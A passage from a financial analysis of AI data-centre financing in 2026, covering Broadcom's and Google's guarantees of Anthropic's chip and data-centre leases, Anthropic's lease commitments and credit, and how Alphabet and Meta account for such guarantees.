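However, Epoch AI's upper bound may not hold for a deal this large. The vehicle had to find buyers for only $4.5 billion of B notes. Selling another $30 billion of unsupported debt would probably have required higher rates, because many insurers would have dropped out and the remaining lenders can lend only so much against one company. The rate on the B notes may also be a little low because their investors would benefit if Broadcom took over the lease. The model's lower figures are reasonable for a small deal that investors would have bought without the guarantee. For this $34.5 billion deal, the guarantee's main benefit may be that it let Anthropic borrow so much at once.

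Broadcom can offer this support cheaply if it sells more chips as a result. If the yearly chance of default is 2.5% and 40% of the supported debt can be recovered from the racks, Broadcom's expected loss over the life of the deal is about $1.2 billion, or 3.5% of the $34.5 billion. Its semiconductor business had an operating margin of 62% in the quarter to 3 May 2026. The margin is probably much lower on complete racks, which contain other companies' parts, but even 4% would cover the expected loss if the guarantee made the sale possible.

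### What tranche B shows about Anthropic's credit

Investors wanted 8.5% to lend against Anthropic's payments and the racks alone. KBRA rated Anthropic one notch below investment grade in the same month. Two months earlier CoreWeave, whose rating was also junk, had begun paying 9.75% on unsecured notes.

The 8.5% rate is a poor guide to how likely investors thought a default was. In the model above, it implies a 12% chance that Anthropic defaults within five years. If B investors expected to recover half their money, the same rate would imply 23%. Junior investors also usually want a higher return than senior investors for taking concentrated risk, which would make their actual estimate of the chance of default lower than the rate implies.

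An ordinary Anthropic bond could carry a higher or lower interest rate than tranche B. Anthropic needs the racks to serve its customers, so even in bankruptcy it might keep paying this rent after it stopped paying other creditors. But B investors have a claim only on the assets that back their loan, and up to $30 billion of senior debt comes first. Tranche B's rate may also be out of date. Epoch AI notes that much of the financing for Anthropic's expansion came together in early 2026, before its revenue jumped.

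### How fast the racks lose value

Lenders can rely on the racks as collateral only if the rent repays the debt at least as fast as the racks lose value. Estimates of an AI chip's useful life range from about three to seven years. The table shows $100 of racks bought entirely with debt at 6% interest, repaid from rent in equal monthly payments over five years. It assumes that resale value falls by the same amount each year and that all three tranches shrink in proportion.

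| Years after delivery | Total debt left | A1 and A2 debt left | Value if life is 3 years | Value if life is 5 years | Value if life is 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82 | $72 | $67 | $80 | $86 |
| 2 | $64 | $55 | $33 | $60 | $71 |
| 3 | $44 | $38 | $0 | $40 | $57 |
| 4 | $22 | $20 | $0 | $20 | $43 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $29 |

If the racks last seven years, a sale would repay all the lenders at any point. If they last five, it would repay A1 and A2, but B investors would lose about a fifth of what they were still owed if the sale came after one year, and more than four-fifths if it came after four. If the racks last only three years, Broadcom's worst case is a default at the end of the third year, when it would owe about $13 billion on the full deal, assuming all the racks had arrived together.

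Broadcom's own sales could lower the resale value of the vehicle's chips. The wider programme aims for about twenty times the capacity that the June vehicle is buying, and Anthropic is due to receive the next generation of TPUs from 2027. If newer chips do more work with the same electricity, a data centre short of power has good reason to replace the old ones. Custom chips also have fewer potential buyers than the GPUs that neoclouds usually pledge to their lenders.

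Old chips can still earn good money while computing capacity is scarce. In 2026, CoreWeave was charging more per megawatt for short contracts than for long ones, which suggests that customers badly needed whatever was available. But a default is most likely in a slump, so the chips' resale price then matters more to Broadcom than their average price over the next five years.

### The larger vehicle of October 2026

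Less than five months later, lenders agreed to a similar deal almost twice the size. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new vehicle that will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries expected to start in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the collateral. Blackstone alone is providing the committed second-lien money, which ranks behind the first-lien debt.

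Broadcom's residual value support equals the amount of the first-lien debt. The announcement does not specify how much of the $63 billion is first-lien debt, but if the split is the same as in June, Broadcom is supporting about $55 billion. The announcement also gives no interest rates, so it does not show whether investors had become more willing to lend without Broadcom's support.

### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

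In both vehicles, outside investors supply the debt and Broadcom pays only after a default. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will also finance some of Anthropic's rent directly by accepting up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the quarterly fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom under an equipment lease (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

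Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion for TPU capacity under a five-year lease, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (Wang, Vinn and Cherney, 2026). The notes could pay for about a third of that. They would help Anthropic most in the early years, when it has to pay for new chips before it has earned much from them.

The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash. Every quarter, the interest becomes part of the principal and starts to earn interest itself. A $1 billion note at 9% grows to

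$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)⁴ = $1.093 billion

after one year and would reach $1.56 billion after five. At 13%, it would reach $1.90 billion after five years.

How much Anthropic owes at the end of the lease depends on when it uses the notes. If the fees are spread evenly, they come to $6.26 billion a quarter. Paying a third of every fee with notes would leave Anthropic owing about $52 billion, including $10 billion of interest. If it paid the earliest fees entirely with notes, it would use up the $42 billion in less than two years and owe about $60 billion.

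Broadcom may bring in a financing partner. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, a right that is valuable if the share price rises, so a lender without it would probably want more than 9%. It is hard to say how much more, because Anthropic left several conversion prices out of the financing contracts it published. Broadcom also profits from the lease, so it may have accepted a lower rate than an outside lender would.

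Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its share offering. In mid-November 2026, it was still preparing to offer 825 million shares and had not published a price.

Anthropic could not count on the notes in a crisis. Wang and colleagues report that it warned investors certain defaults could make much of its lease bill due immediately and also limit its use of the notes to pay that bill. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more.

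Anthropic cannot use the notes to pay its rent to the June vehicle, because the notes cover only fees owed to Broadcom and the vehicle's lenders need cash. How the notes relate to the October vehicle is less clear. That vehicle's chips are part of Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom for capacity from 2027, and the $125.2 billion lease probably is too. If Broadcom accepts notes as rent for chips that the vehicle owns, someone, probably Broadcom, still has to pay the vehicle's lenders in cash. Broadcom would then be lending Anthropic the rent while guaranteeing most of the vehicle's debt, and it could lose money on both if Anthropic defaulted.

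### Nvidia's support for AI borrowers

Wang and colleagues reported that Nvidia, Broadcom's larger rival, had already used its financial strength to increase its chip sales. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told them that Nvidia was committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom had to follow.

Lenders may lose the same amount whether a chip company invests in a vehicle or guarantees its debt. Suppose a vehicle buys $20 billion of chips, the lab defaults immediately, and the chips sell for $15 billion. If the chip company had invested $2 billion and lenders had provided the other $18 billion, the lenders would lose $3 billion. The lenders would also lose $3 billion if they had provided the whole $20 billion and the chip company had guaranteed the first $2 billion of losses.

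With an investment, the supplier puts money into the vehicle at the start, so lenders do not depend on its ability to pay years later. A guarantee requires no cash unless the lab defaults, so the supplier can support far more debt. A plan to invest, or talks about a guarantee, gives lenders no protection until the supplier signs a binding contract.

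## Google's guarantees of leases signed by Anthropic, June to November 2026

At Lake Mariner and the four similar projects, Fluidstack signed the lease and Anthropic was Fluidstack's customer. By June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sign leases itself. It had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres with over a gigawatt of combined capacity, and had discussed financial support from Google, according to a report in The Information summarised in Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Two large deals followed, for campuses that Nexus Data Centers is building for Anthropic in Texas and TeraWulf is building for it in Kentucky. In both, Google backs payments that Anthropic owes directly.

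### What changes when the lab is the tenant

Removing Fluidstack from the payment chain leaves one fewer company that can fail. Suppose Anthropic has a 2.5% chance of defaulting each year, and Fluidstack has an independent 3% chance of failing. The chance of the landlord's rent going unpaid in a given year would be 1 − 0.975 × 0.97, or about 5.4%, if Fluidstack is the tenant, and 2.5% if Anthropic is. The difference matters most to lenders when Google's support has not started or has already ended, because they can then rely only on the tenant.

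Signing leases itself also gives Anthropic more secure use of its buildings. At Lake Mariner, Google could take over Fluidstack's lease and would then have to offer customers like Anthropic only 12 months of access. A company that holds the lease can stay as long as it pays, and American bankruptcy law generally lets even an insolvent tenant keep a lease if it pays the arrears and can show that it will meet the lease's terms. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes an approach called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips and houses them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. Fluidstack is one of the companies that provide development and operating services. If Fluidstack failed, Anthropic would need a new operator but could keep the building.

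Anthropic's Kentucky lease runs for 20 years and should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion, Chen (2026) reported in *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*. Spread evenly, that is $950 million a year. Discounted at 7%, the payments are worth about $10 billion when the lease begins, and Anthropic then records a liability of roughly that size on its balance sheet. Google's guarantee does not reduce this liability. If Google paid TeraWulf, Anthropic would owe Google the money instead, because a guarantor that pays normally acquires the landlord's claim on the tenant.

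### The loans for the Nexus campus

The Texas campus covers 2,900 acres in Hubbard, about 70 miles south of Dallas, and is the first project Nexus has tried to develop. In September 2025 the investment firm Eagle Point began work on a loan of about $150 million, secured on the land. Then Anthropic won a bidding process to become the main tenant, and Google agreed to support the senior debt. According to 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the financing then became easier to arrange. Eagle Point's loan grew to $1.3 billion, part of a package of about $16 billion. Anthropic and Google joined too close together to tell how much of the loan's growth came from Google's credit and how much from having a tenant at all.

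观点新媒体's *Anthropic数据中心拟获150亿美元银团贷款 谷歌提供有限担保* (2026) reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley were still negotiating a $15 billion loan for the campus and its power plant at the end of July. Quartz describes a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit line. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt, and the revolving credit line lets Nexus borrow, repay and borrow again. If the credit line is about $1 billion, it and the bridge loan add up to the reported total when combined with Eagle Point's $1.3 billion.

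The financing appears to have closed in August. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, reports that the $1.3 billion loan had closed. Eagle Point said the loan completed the funding of the first phase and let Nexus make its final decision to build. A developer could hardly make that decision without a commitment for the other $15 billion. The deal and its interest rates are private.

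Dina describes Google's promise as a guarantee of the safer debt, while Quartz, citing Reuters, describes it as a guarantee of Anthropic's obligations under four leases and the related power contracts. The difference would matter if Nexus never finished the campus, because Google would then clearly have to pay only if it had guaranteed the debt. Quartz's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and more like Google's earlier deals.

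Google also limited its support to the minimum that lenders required. Suppose Anthropic's payments leave Nexus $2 billion a year after operating costs. Repaying $14 billion over 20 years at 7% takes about $1.32 billion a year, so the senior lenders could be repaid if Google guaranteed two-thirds of that $2 billion. If Anthropic defaulted and Google paid only that amount, nothing would be left for Eagle Point and its fellow lenders.

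Those lenders have a weaker claim because they made a "HoldCo" loan, which goes to a holding company above the one that owns the project. The holding company receives cash only after the project has paid its senior lenders. Google's guarantee still helps the HoldCo lenders indirectly while Anthropic keeps paying. Every percentage point it takes off the interest on $14 billion leaves the holding company another $140 million a year, more than a tenth of the $1.3 billion loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the HoldCo lenders bear much of the loss.

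In return for its support, Google expects to receive about 20% of the data-centre and power project. If the finished campus were worth $20 billion and carried $15.3 billion of debt, the owners' equity would be $4.7 billion and Google's share would be worth $940 million. If the campus then lost a quarter of its value, Google's share would be worth nothing. Such a fall is most likely when AI companies are struggling to pay their rent, so the share could lose its value just as the guarantee began to cost Google money.

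Nexus still has to replace the bridge loan. It may do so by selling high-yield bonds in late 2026, but it needs a credit rating first, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026). The bond buyers would depend on Google's guarantee for much longer than the banks, which expected repayment within a few years.

### Why Google guarantees the power contracts

The Hubbard campus will generate its own electricity from a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant. Anthropic has agreed to buy the power under separate contracts, so both its rent and its electricity payments help repay Nexus's debt. A guarantee of the rent alone would leave the lenders unprotected if Anthropic stopped paying for electricity. It would also be of limited use to Google, which might take over four leases after a default but have no right to the electricity.

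These contracts can last much longer than the chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's prospectus says that some of its dedicated power and data-centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years and prices that rise each year. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years. If Nexus's plant cost $4 billion, and it borrowed the full amount at 7% and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, it would still owe $3.4 billion when the first chip lease ended, $2.7 billion after ten years and $1.5 billion after fifteen. The lenders need Anthropic, or someone else, to keep buying power through about four generations of chips.

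Some of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, and some also require it to pay for fuel, with no cap on the price. A 1.6-gigawatt plant that runs at 80% of capacity and burns 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour uses about 78 trillion BTU a year. Each $1 increase in the gas price per million BTU would therefore add about $78 million to the yearly bill. A guarantor of such a contract has good reason to insist on a limit, since it controls neither the price of gas nor how much of the power Anthropic uses.

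As long as computing capacity is scarce, the lender to Hubbard's gas plant has some protection if the tenant stops paying, because other tenants may want the campus. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that on 3 August the governor of Texas paused all new connections of data centres to the state's main grid, and that analysts at BloombergNEF warned the accompanying audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand. This made a campus with its own power more attractive to other tenants, and Eagle Point's loan closed about two weeks later. In a slump, though, Global Data Center Hub would be right that the lender to a gas plant has nothing to fall back on if the tenant stops paying, whereas the lender to a chip lease can at least sell the chips.

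Anthropic has also acted as a guarantor, promising up to $500 million to support the power contract of an American colocation provider, a company that rents out space in data centres. The provider's own credit was presumably not enough for the power seller. Anthropic could easily afford the payment today, but the seller, like Nexus's lenders, also has to consider whether Anthropic could still pay in the later years of the contract.

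### The Kentucky lease

In July 2026 Anthropic signed a lease for about 401 megawatts of computing equipment at TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, the site of a former aluminium smelter. On 4 November TeraWulf announced Google's guarantee of the lease and a contract for the engineering company Fluor to construct the three buildings. TeraWulf expects to hand them over in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026).

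Google guarantees only part of Anthropic's obligations in the TeraWulf project (财联社, *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保*, 2026), and only for part of the lease. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the guarantee begins when the last data hall is running and ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028.

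The starting date of Google's backstop in Kentucky is worse for lenders than at Lake Mariner, where part of Google's support begins with each building. The first Kentucky hall could be earning rent in late 2027 without Google's support, which doesn't begin until the last hall is finished. The backstop could also be very short. If the last hall opened in April 2028 and Anthropic qualified that September, Google would have carried the risk for five months of a 20-year lease.

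Ending the guarantee early benefits Google, which can then use its credit elsewhere. It also benefits Anthropic and TeraWulf if they pay for the guarantee by the year. But lenders take on the risk that Anthropic's rating later falls. Anthropic might earn an investment-grade rating in 2028, which would release Google, and then drop back to junk in a slump two years later. Unless the contract revives the guarantee after a downgrade, the lenders would then depend on Anthropic alone just when its credit had weakened.

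Faisal reports that Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google a fee, whereas at Lake Mariner Google took warrants. A cash fee avoids diluting TeraWulf's shareholders, but it uses up some of the interest saved. If Google guarantees $5 billion, Anthropic has a 2.5% chance of defaulting each year, and Google would lose 40% of the guaranteed amount in a default, Google's expected loss is $50 million a year, or 1% of that amount. With a fee of that size, the guarantee saves money only if it lowers the interest rate by more than one percentage point.

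金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026) reported that TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said the support had improved the terms on which the project could borrow. 智东西 reports that TeraWulf's shares closed 6.6% lower on the day of the announcement. But Moadel reported larger falls that day at two rivals, 18% at Cipher and 9% at IREN, so market sentiment probably explains the drop better than the terms of the guarantee.

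### The planned bonds

In early December TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for its Kentucky project, with Morgan Stanley leading the sale, and planned to add about $1 billion of equity. The bonds did not yet have a rating or an interest rate. The sale relied on the expectation that Anthropic would soon become investment grade, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026).

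| | Lake Mariner | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Capacity | 378 MW | 401 MW |
| Lease | 10 years | 20 years |
| Average yearly rent | $670m | $950m |
| Debt | $3.2bn | About $5bn planned |
| Debt ÷ average yearly rent | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Interest rate | 7.75% | Not set |
| Rating | Ba2 / BB | Not set, but sold as high yield |
| Google's support starts | With each building's lease | When the last hall is running |
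| Google receives | Warrants | A fee |

The longer lease is Kentucky's main advantage. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf will have to refinance most of its notes in 2030. In Kentucky, equal yearly payments of about $500 million would repay $5 billion at 7.75% over 20 years. If the rent rises by 3% a year, it would start at about $710 million, or 1.4 times those payments before running costs. The rent can therefore repay the whole debt, as it can at River Bend, if TeraWulf sells bonds with long enough terms.

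The main weakness is the construction period. Investors who lend in December 2026 would wait well over a year for Google's support, and TeraWulf would owe interest throughout. At 7.75%, interest on $5 billion is $387.5 million a year, or about $484 million over the first 15 months, nearly a tenth of the money raised. Interest earned on unspent cash would offset some of that.

Fleury declined to predict the rate but pointed out that TeraWulf's first project bond was yielding about 7%. If he meant the 7.75% Lake Mariner notes, investors were paying slightly more than face value for them. A 7% yield is probably too low for Kentucky, because part of Google's support at Lake Mariner is already in force and one building there is complete. At a rate between 7% and 7.75%, TeraWulf would owe $350 million to $387.5 million in interest a year. Faisal notes that investors had become choosier about AI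 debt, which could push the rate higher.

Selling new shares to cover a large overrun would be expensive for TeraWulf. In April 2026 it sold 54.5 million shares at $19 and raised about $1.04 billion, partly for Kentucky. At the 4 November closing price of $11.70, it would have to sell about 89 million shares to raise the same sum. The company was then worth $5.84 billion, not much more than the bonds it was about to sell.

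### $321 billion of leases that had not begun

The Kentucky lease is a small part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share offering, shows how much the company relies on leased buildings. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub. On 30 June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, about 667 times that spending and up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

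The leases start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic signed the Kentucky lease in July, so the June figure excludes it. New or amended agreements after 30 June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Anthropic also listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments in June. Adding these figures together could count some obligations twice, because some of the filing's measures overlap.

Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A data center takes years to build, while Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, so it can decide late which ones to install. The risk is that it will owe rent even if demand for its models is lower than expected. Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs in the past, which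 helps explain why it accepts that risk.

According to the prospectus, some of the company's cloud providers and chip partners have supplied capital or credit support for the expansion. If that support ended, Google would still be bound by the terms of the guarantees it had already signed, but developers that had not yet borrowed for their buildings could face higher interest rates. If a developer like TeraWulf had to pay 1.5 percentage points more on $5 billion, it would owe an extra $75 million a year, about 8% of the average Kentucky rent, and would try to pass that on to Anthropic. Some developers might not find enough lenders at any reasonable rate, and Anthropic would then have to wait longer for its data centres or pay for them itself.

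Anthropic says in its filing that it expects a growing share of its computing investment to be its own capital spending and other commitments, including leases.

### Anthropic's own credit

KBRA's BB+ rating from June 2026 is too low to release Google from its Kentucky guarantee. The rating predates Anthropic's listing on 19 November, which raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, according to Faisal. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, gave a price range of $70 to $78 and showed the company selling 97% of the shares. Anthropic's proceeds and the $112.4 billion of cash it held in June total about $190 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since. That is about 2.7 times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September.

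Anthropic's commitments look harder to meet in the years after that. Of the $895.4 billion total, $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to 金融界. That averages about $105 billion a year from October 2026, while annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. Computing costs took 58% of third-quarter revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic can cover the gap from its cash for several years, but an agency rating 20-year obligations has to consider whether it can pay after that.

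Each new lease adds to those obligations and makes a strong rating harder to earn, even though TeraWulf is selling its bonds on the expectation of one. More capacity should also bring more revenue, so the leases could eventually help the rating. But Anthropic will pay little rent in Kentucky before late 2027, and the agencies will probably have to issue their first ratings before they can see what the campus earns.

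Anthropic can already borrow some money without a guarantor. Banks have agreed to lend it up to $15 billion, and Rijo lists a credit agreement among the exhibits to the prospectus. The bank loan commitment is better evidence of Anthropic's own creditworthiness than the notes Broadcom will accept as chip rent, because Broadcom profits from the lease. But the banks could expect repayment from cash Anthropic already held, while the landlords' lenders have to wait up to 20 years for repayment.

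## What the promises do to the guarantors' accounts and credit ratings

When Google guarantees Anthropic's rent, it shifts some risk from the landlord's lenders to its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports these promises in its quarterly accounts. At the end of June 2026, its data-centre backstops could have cost it up to $43.8 billion, but its balance sheet showed a liability of only $815 million for them.

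### Alphabet's credit derivatives

Alphabet records the backstops as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the June quarter gives their notional amount and fair value for both December and June. The notional amount, the larger number, is the most Alphabet could have to pay. The fair value is roughly what Alphabet would have to pay another company today to take over the promises.

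| End of | Notional amount | Recorded liability | Liability ÷ notional |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.5bn | – | – |
| December 2025 | $16.9bn | $69m | 0.4% |
| June 2026 | $43.8bn | $815m | 1.9% |
| September 2026 | $48.0bn | – | – |

The first figure comes from 张, in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, and the last from Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. According to Sean, Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of backstops not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, a computing venture with Blackstone. Guarantees that help other companies order power equipment came to $22.8 billion. With the $48 billion, these amounts add up to $98.5 billion, the total that Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from the September filing.

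The promises have also grown larger per megawatt. 张 reports that Google was backing leases at about ten projects with a combined capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts. That works out to about $18 million per megawatt, compared with about $8.5 million at Lake Mariner, where the promise was $3.2 billion for 378 MW. Newer backstops therefore probably cover more of the rent, and Sean notes that some also cover the power bill.

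To estimate the fair value, Alphabet weights the possible outcomes by their probability. For a single backstop, the calculation looks roughly like this, added up over every year of the lease:

chance of default that year × amount still guaranteed × share Google would lose ÷ (1 + risk-free rate)^years

The amount still guaranteed falls as the tenant pays its rent. If the tenant defaulted, Google would usually lose only part of the remaining amount, because it could use or sublet the building.

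Alphabet lists default rates, risk-free interest rates and its contractual rights among the inputs, but does not give their values. Several combinations would produce a liability close to $815 million. If the guaranteed amount falls evenly to zero over ten years and the risk-free rate is 4%, a 1% yearly chance of default and a 40% loss on whatever Google still guarantees would give about $805 million. Under the same assumptions, the 2.5% chance used earlier for Anthropic would give about $1.9 billion with a 40% loss, and $815 million only if Google lost about 17%.

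Alphabet therefore seems either more confident in its tenants than Anthropic's junior lenders are, or fairly sure it could use the buildings. The backstops' value is also lower because they start late. 张 reports that they had not taken effect because the projects were unfinished.

Alphabet updates the fair value of these contracts every quarter and reports the change as a gain or loss. In the first half of 2026 it lost $77 million on them, but the liability rose by $746 million. The other $669 million was probably the starting value of new promises, which is not a loss if Google received warrants or fees of equal value. The notional amount grew by $26.8 billion over the same period, so the new promises started at about 2.5% of notional, six times the ratio in December. Google seems to have taken on riskier or longer promises in 2026, or ones that cover a larger share of any loss.

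### Which number to use

Alphabet had $98.2 billion of long-term debt at the end of June. The backstops would increase that by 0.8% if counted at their recorded value and by 45% if counted at their notional amount. The cost of a default would depend on what Google could do with the buildings. The table covers the case in which every guaranteed tenant defaults at once with the full $43.8 billion outstanding, and its figures are undiscounted.

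| Share of the guaranteed amount Google recovers by using or subletting the buildings | Cost to Google | Cost ÷ long-term debt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | 0% |
| 80% | $8.8bn | 9% |
| 50% | $21.9bn | 22% |
| 0% | $43.8bn | 45% |

In ordinary times, a rating analyst can reasonably use the recorded value of a guarantee. Google itself is short of space. Sean reports that by September it had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun. If one tenant failed while computing capacity was scarce, Google could move into the building instead of renting another, and the guarantee might cost it very little.

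To estimate losses in a downturn, an analyst should start from the notional amount and subtract only what the buildings could earn at depressed rents. Google would probably need less space, and subtenants would be scarce. Defaults would also tend to happen together, because Anthropic is the customer behind many of these leases. The $815 million is a probability-weighted average that reflects a small chance of losing many billions, not an amount Alphabet would actually have to pay.

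Alphabet could manage even the worst case in the table. Google could take over the leases and pay rent as it fell due, so $43.8 billion spread over ten years would cost $4.4 billion a year. Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. The company also held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, although $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

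Alphabet says the notional amount excludes any cash or equity that Google would receive from a developer after paying to end a backstop, so the amount is too high in that respect. But it may also be too low, because the rent Google would owe after taking over a lease can exceed the announced backstop, as at Lake Mariner.

### Why Alphabet leaves out the vehicles' debt

Alphabet's balance sheet also leaves out the guaranteed buildings and the debt developers took on to build them. Alphabet says it does not consolidate the data-centre companies it supports because it does not control their most important activities. Meta had to make the same argument about the Hyperion venture, but Alphabet's case is stronger.

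Meta manages the construction of its campus and will be the only tenant. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf manages construction and Fluidstack is the tenant. Google could suffer a significant loss there, which meets one half of the consolidation test, but it doesn't meet the other half because it doesn't run the project unless there is a default. Warrants or a minority stake would not normally give it that control.

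The five Fluidstack projects had $15.2 billion of debt. If Alphabet had been required to consolidate all five, its long-term debt in June would have been about 15% higher, however unlikely a default was, and its assets would have included the buildings. Alphabet did have to consolidate Intersect, an energy developer it bought in March 2026. The purchase added $5.1 billion of property and $1.2 billion of debt to its accounts.

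A default could change whether a guarantor is considered to control a vehicle, because US rules require companies to keep reassessing this. If Google took over a lease, it would decide who used the building, and it would at least have to record the remaining rent as its own lease liability. That liability would then appear on Alphabet's balance sheet when its lenders were already worried about AI.

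### Leases that have not begun

Alphabet's backstops are small compared with the rent the hyperscalers have agreed to pay. In its February 2026 paper, Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, using their accounts for the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. A company discloses such leases in a footnote but does not record a liability until it can use the building.

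The $662 billion equaled 113% of the five companies' existing debt as Moody's measures it, which implies about $586 billion of debt. Moody's adds leases to a company's debt once they begin, at their discounted value. If the payments were spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 5%, they would raise that debt by about $458 billion, or 78%.

Moody's expects higher earnings to offset part of that increase but considers the growth and profitability of AI very uncertain. Leasing saves a hyperscaler the cost of construction but makes it less flexible, because it cannot sell a rented data centre or pledge it for a loan in a bad year.

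Under this method, Alphabet's leases would add far more to its debt than its guarantees would. Moody's normally adds a financial guarantee to debt at its recorded value, and only if that value is material to the company, which Alphabet's $815 million may not be. The $130.5 billion of leases Alphabet had signed by September would add about $92 billion, assuming it paid them evenly over 15 years and Moody's discounted them at 4.8%, the average rate on the dollar notes Alphabet sold early in 2026.

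### Between "reasonably certain" and "probable"

These totals may still be too low, because they include only the rent that accounting rules count as committed. The problem is greatest for leases like Hyperion's, with a first term of four years and debt that runs for more than 20. Meta has to make two judgements about such a lease:

1. It counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's describes this as a high bar, a certainty of more than 70%.
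2. It counts a payment under its residual value guarantee only if the payment is "probable". Two things have to happen first: the lease has to end, and the building has to be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

A company that thinks it will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain, can record neither the rent for staying nor the payment for leaving. In the earlier example, Meta could leave Hyperion by paying $9 billion or stay for another four years at a rent of $12.3 billion. If it had a 60% chance of staying, it could record neither amount.

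| Meta's choice | Chance | Cost to Meta | Recorded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew for four years | 60% | $12.3bn | $0 |
| Leave and pay the shortfall | 40% | $9.0bn | $0 |
| Expected cost | | $11.0bn | $0 |

Meta is certain to pay at least $9 billion here, but neither possible payment is likely enough on its own to count. The gap between what Meta must pay and what counts can be wider if the company judges the guarantee's two conditions together. If there is an 80% chance that Meta leaves and a 75% chance that the campus has lost enough value, the chance of a guarantee payment is 60%.

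The length of the lease also makes a large difference to the first judgement. Discounted at 5%, Meta's first four years of rent at Hyperion are worth about $10.9 billion when the lease begins. If Meta had to count all 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $38.3 billion.

Under US rules, a company normally records a guarantee at fair value when it signs, even if it is very unlikely to have to pay. A residual value guarantee in the company's own lease is an exception.

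| Promise | Most the company could pay | Recorded liability | When the company records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's data-centre backstops, June 2026 | $43.8bn | $815m | At signing, with updates every quarter |
| Alphabet's power-equipment guarantees, June 2026 | $7.6bn | Not material | At signing |
| Meta's Hyperion guarantee, December 2025 | About $28bn | $0 | When a payment becomes probable |

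If Meta valued its guarantee at 1.9% of the maximum, as Alphabet did with its own, it would record about $520 million. The right figure could be higher or lower, because Meta decides whether to leave, while Alphabet's guarantees depend on whether other companies default. But zero is a poor estimate, because Meta's guarantee helped a vehicle borrow $27.3 billion. International accounting rules set a lower threshold for recording such a guarantee, because they have a tenant record whatever it expects to pay.

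The hyperscalers have a good case that they are following the rules. The right to leave after four years is valuable, and recording a liability for 20 years of rent would treat Meta as if it had no such right. Recording both the later rent and the guarantee payment would also count two costs when Meta can owe only one of them at each renewal. Moody's accepts that companies can justify this accounting. Whether Meta stays in 2033 depends partly on whether it wants to buy a new generation of chips for the campus, and nobody can be reasonably certain about that in 2026. Moody's also thinks it reasonable to value the guarantee at or near zero before Meta moves in.

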